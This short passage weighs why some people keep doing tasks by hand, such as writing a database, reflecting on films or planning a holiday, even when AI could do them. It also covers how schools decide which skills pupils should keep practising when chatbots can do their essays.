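Some people want to be able to do something whether or not a machine can do it better. Molina, who builds databases for a living, wondered at the first obstacle why an LLM shouldn't just write a small one, but still chose to write it by hand as an exercise. Masley wouldn't outsource the thoughts he has after a film, and Johannes feels the same about planning a holiday or writing to a friend. Johannes says this is partly a matter of values and doesn't depend on research into anyone's abilities.

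Experiments can show how using AI affects a skill, but not whether the skill is worth having. A person who has AI do her writing may not get better at it. That matters if she wants to write well, but she may not care if she only wants a letter to her insurance company. Schools have a harder decision because they choose for pupils who don't yet know what they will want to be good at. A 14-year-old who has a chatbot write all her essays may later wish she could write, and would then have to start as a beginner.
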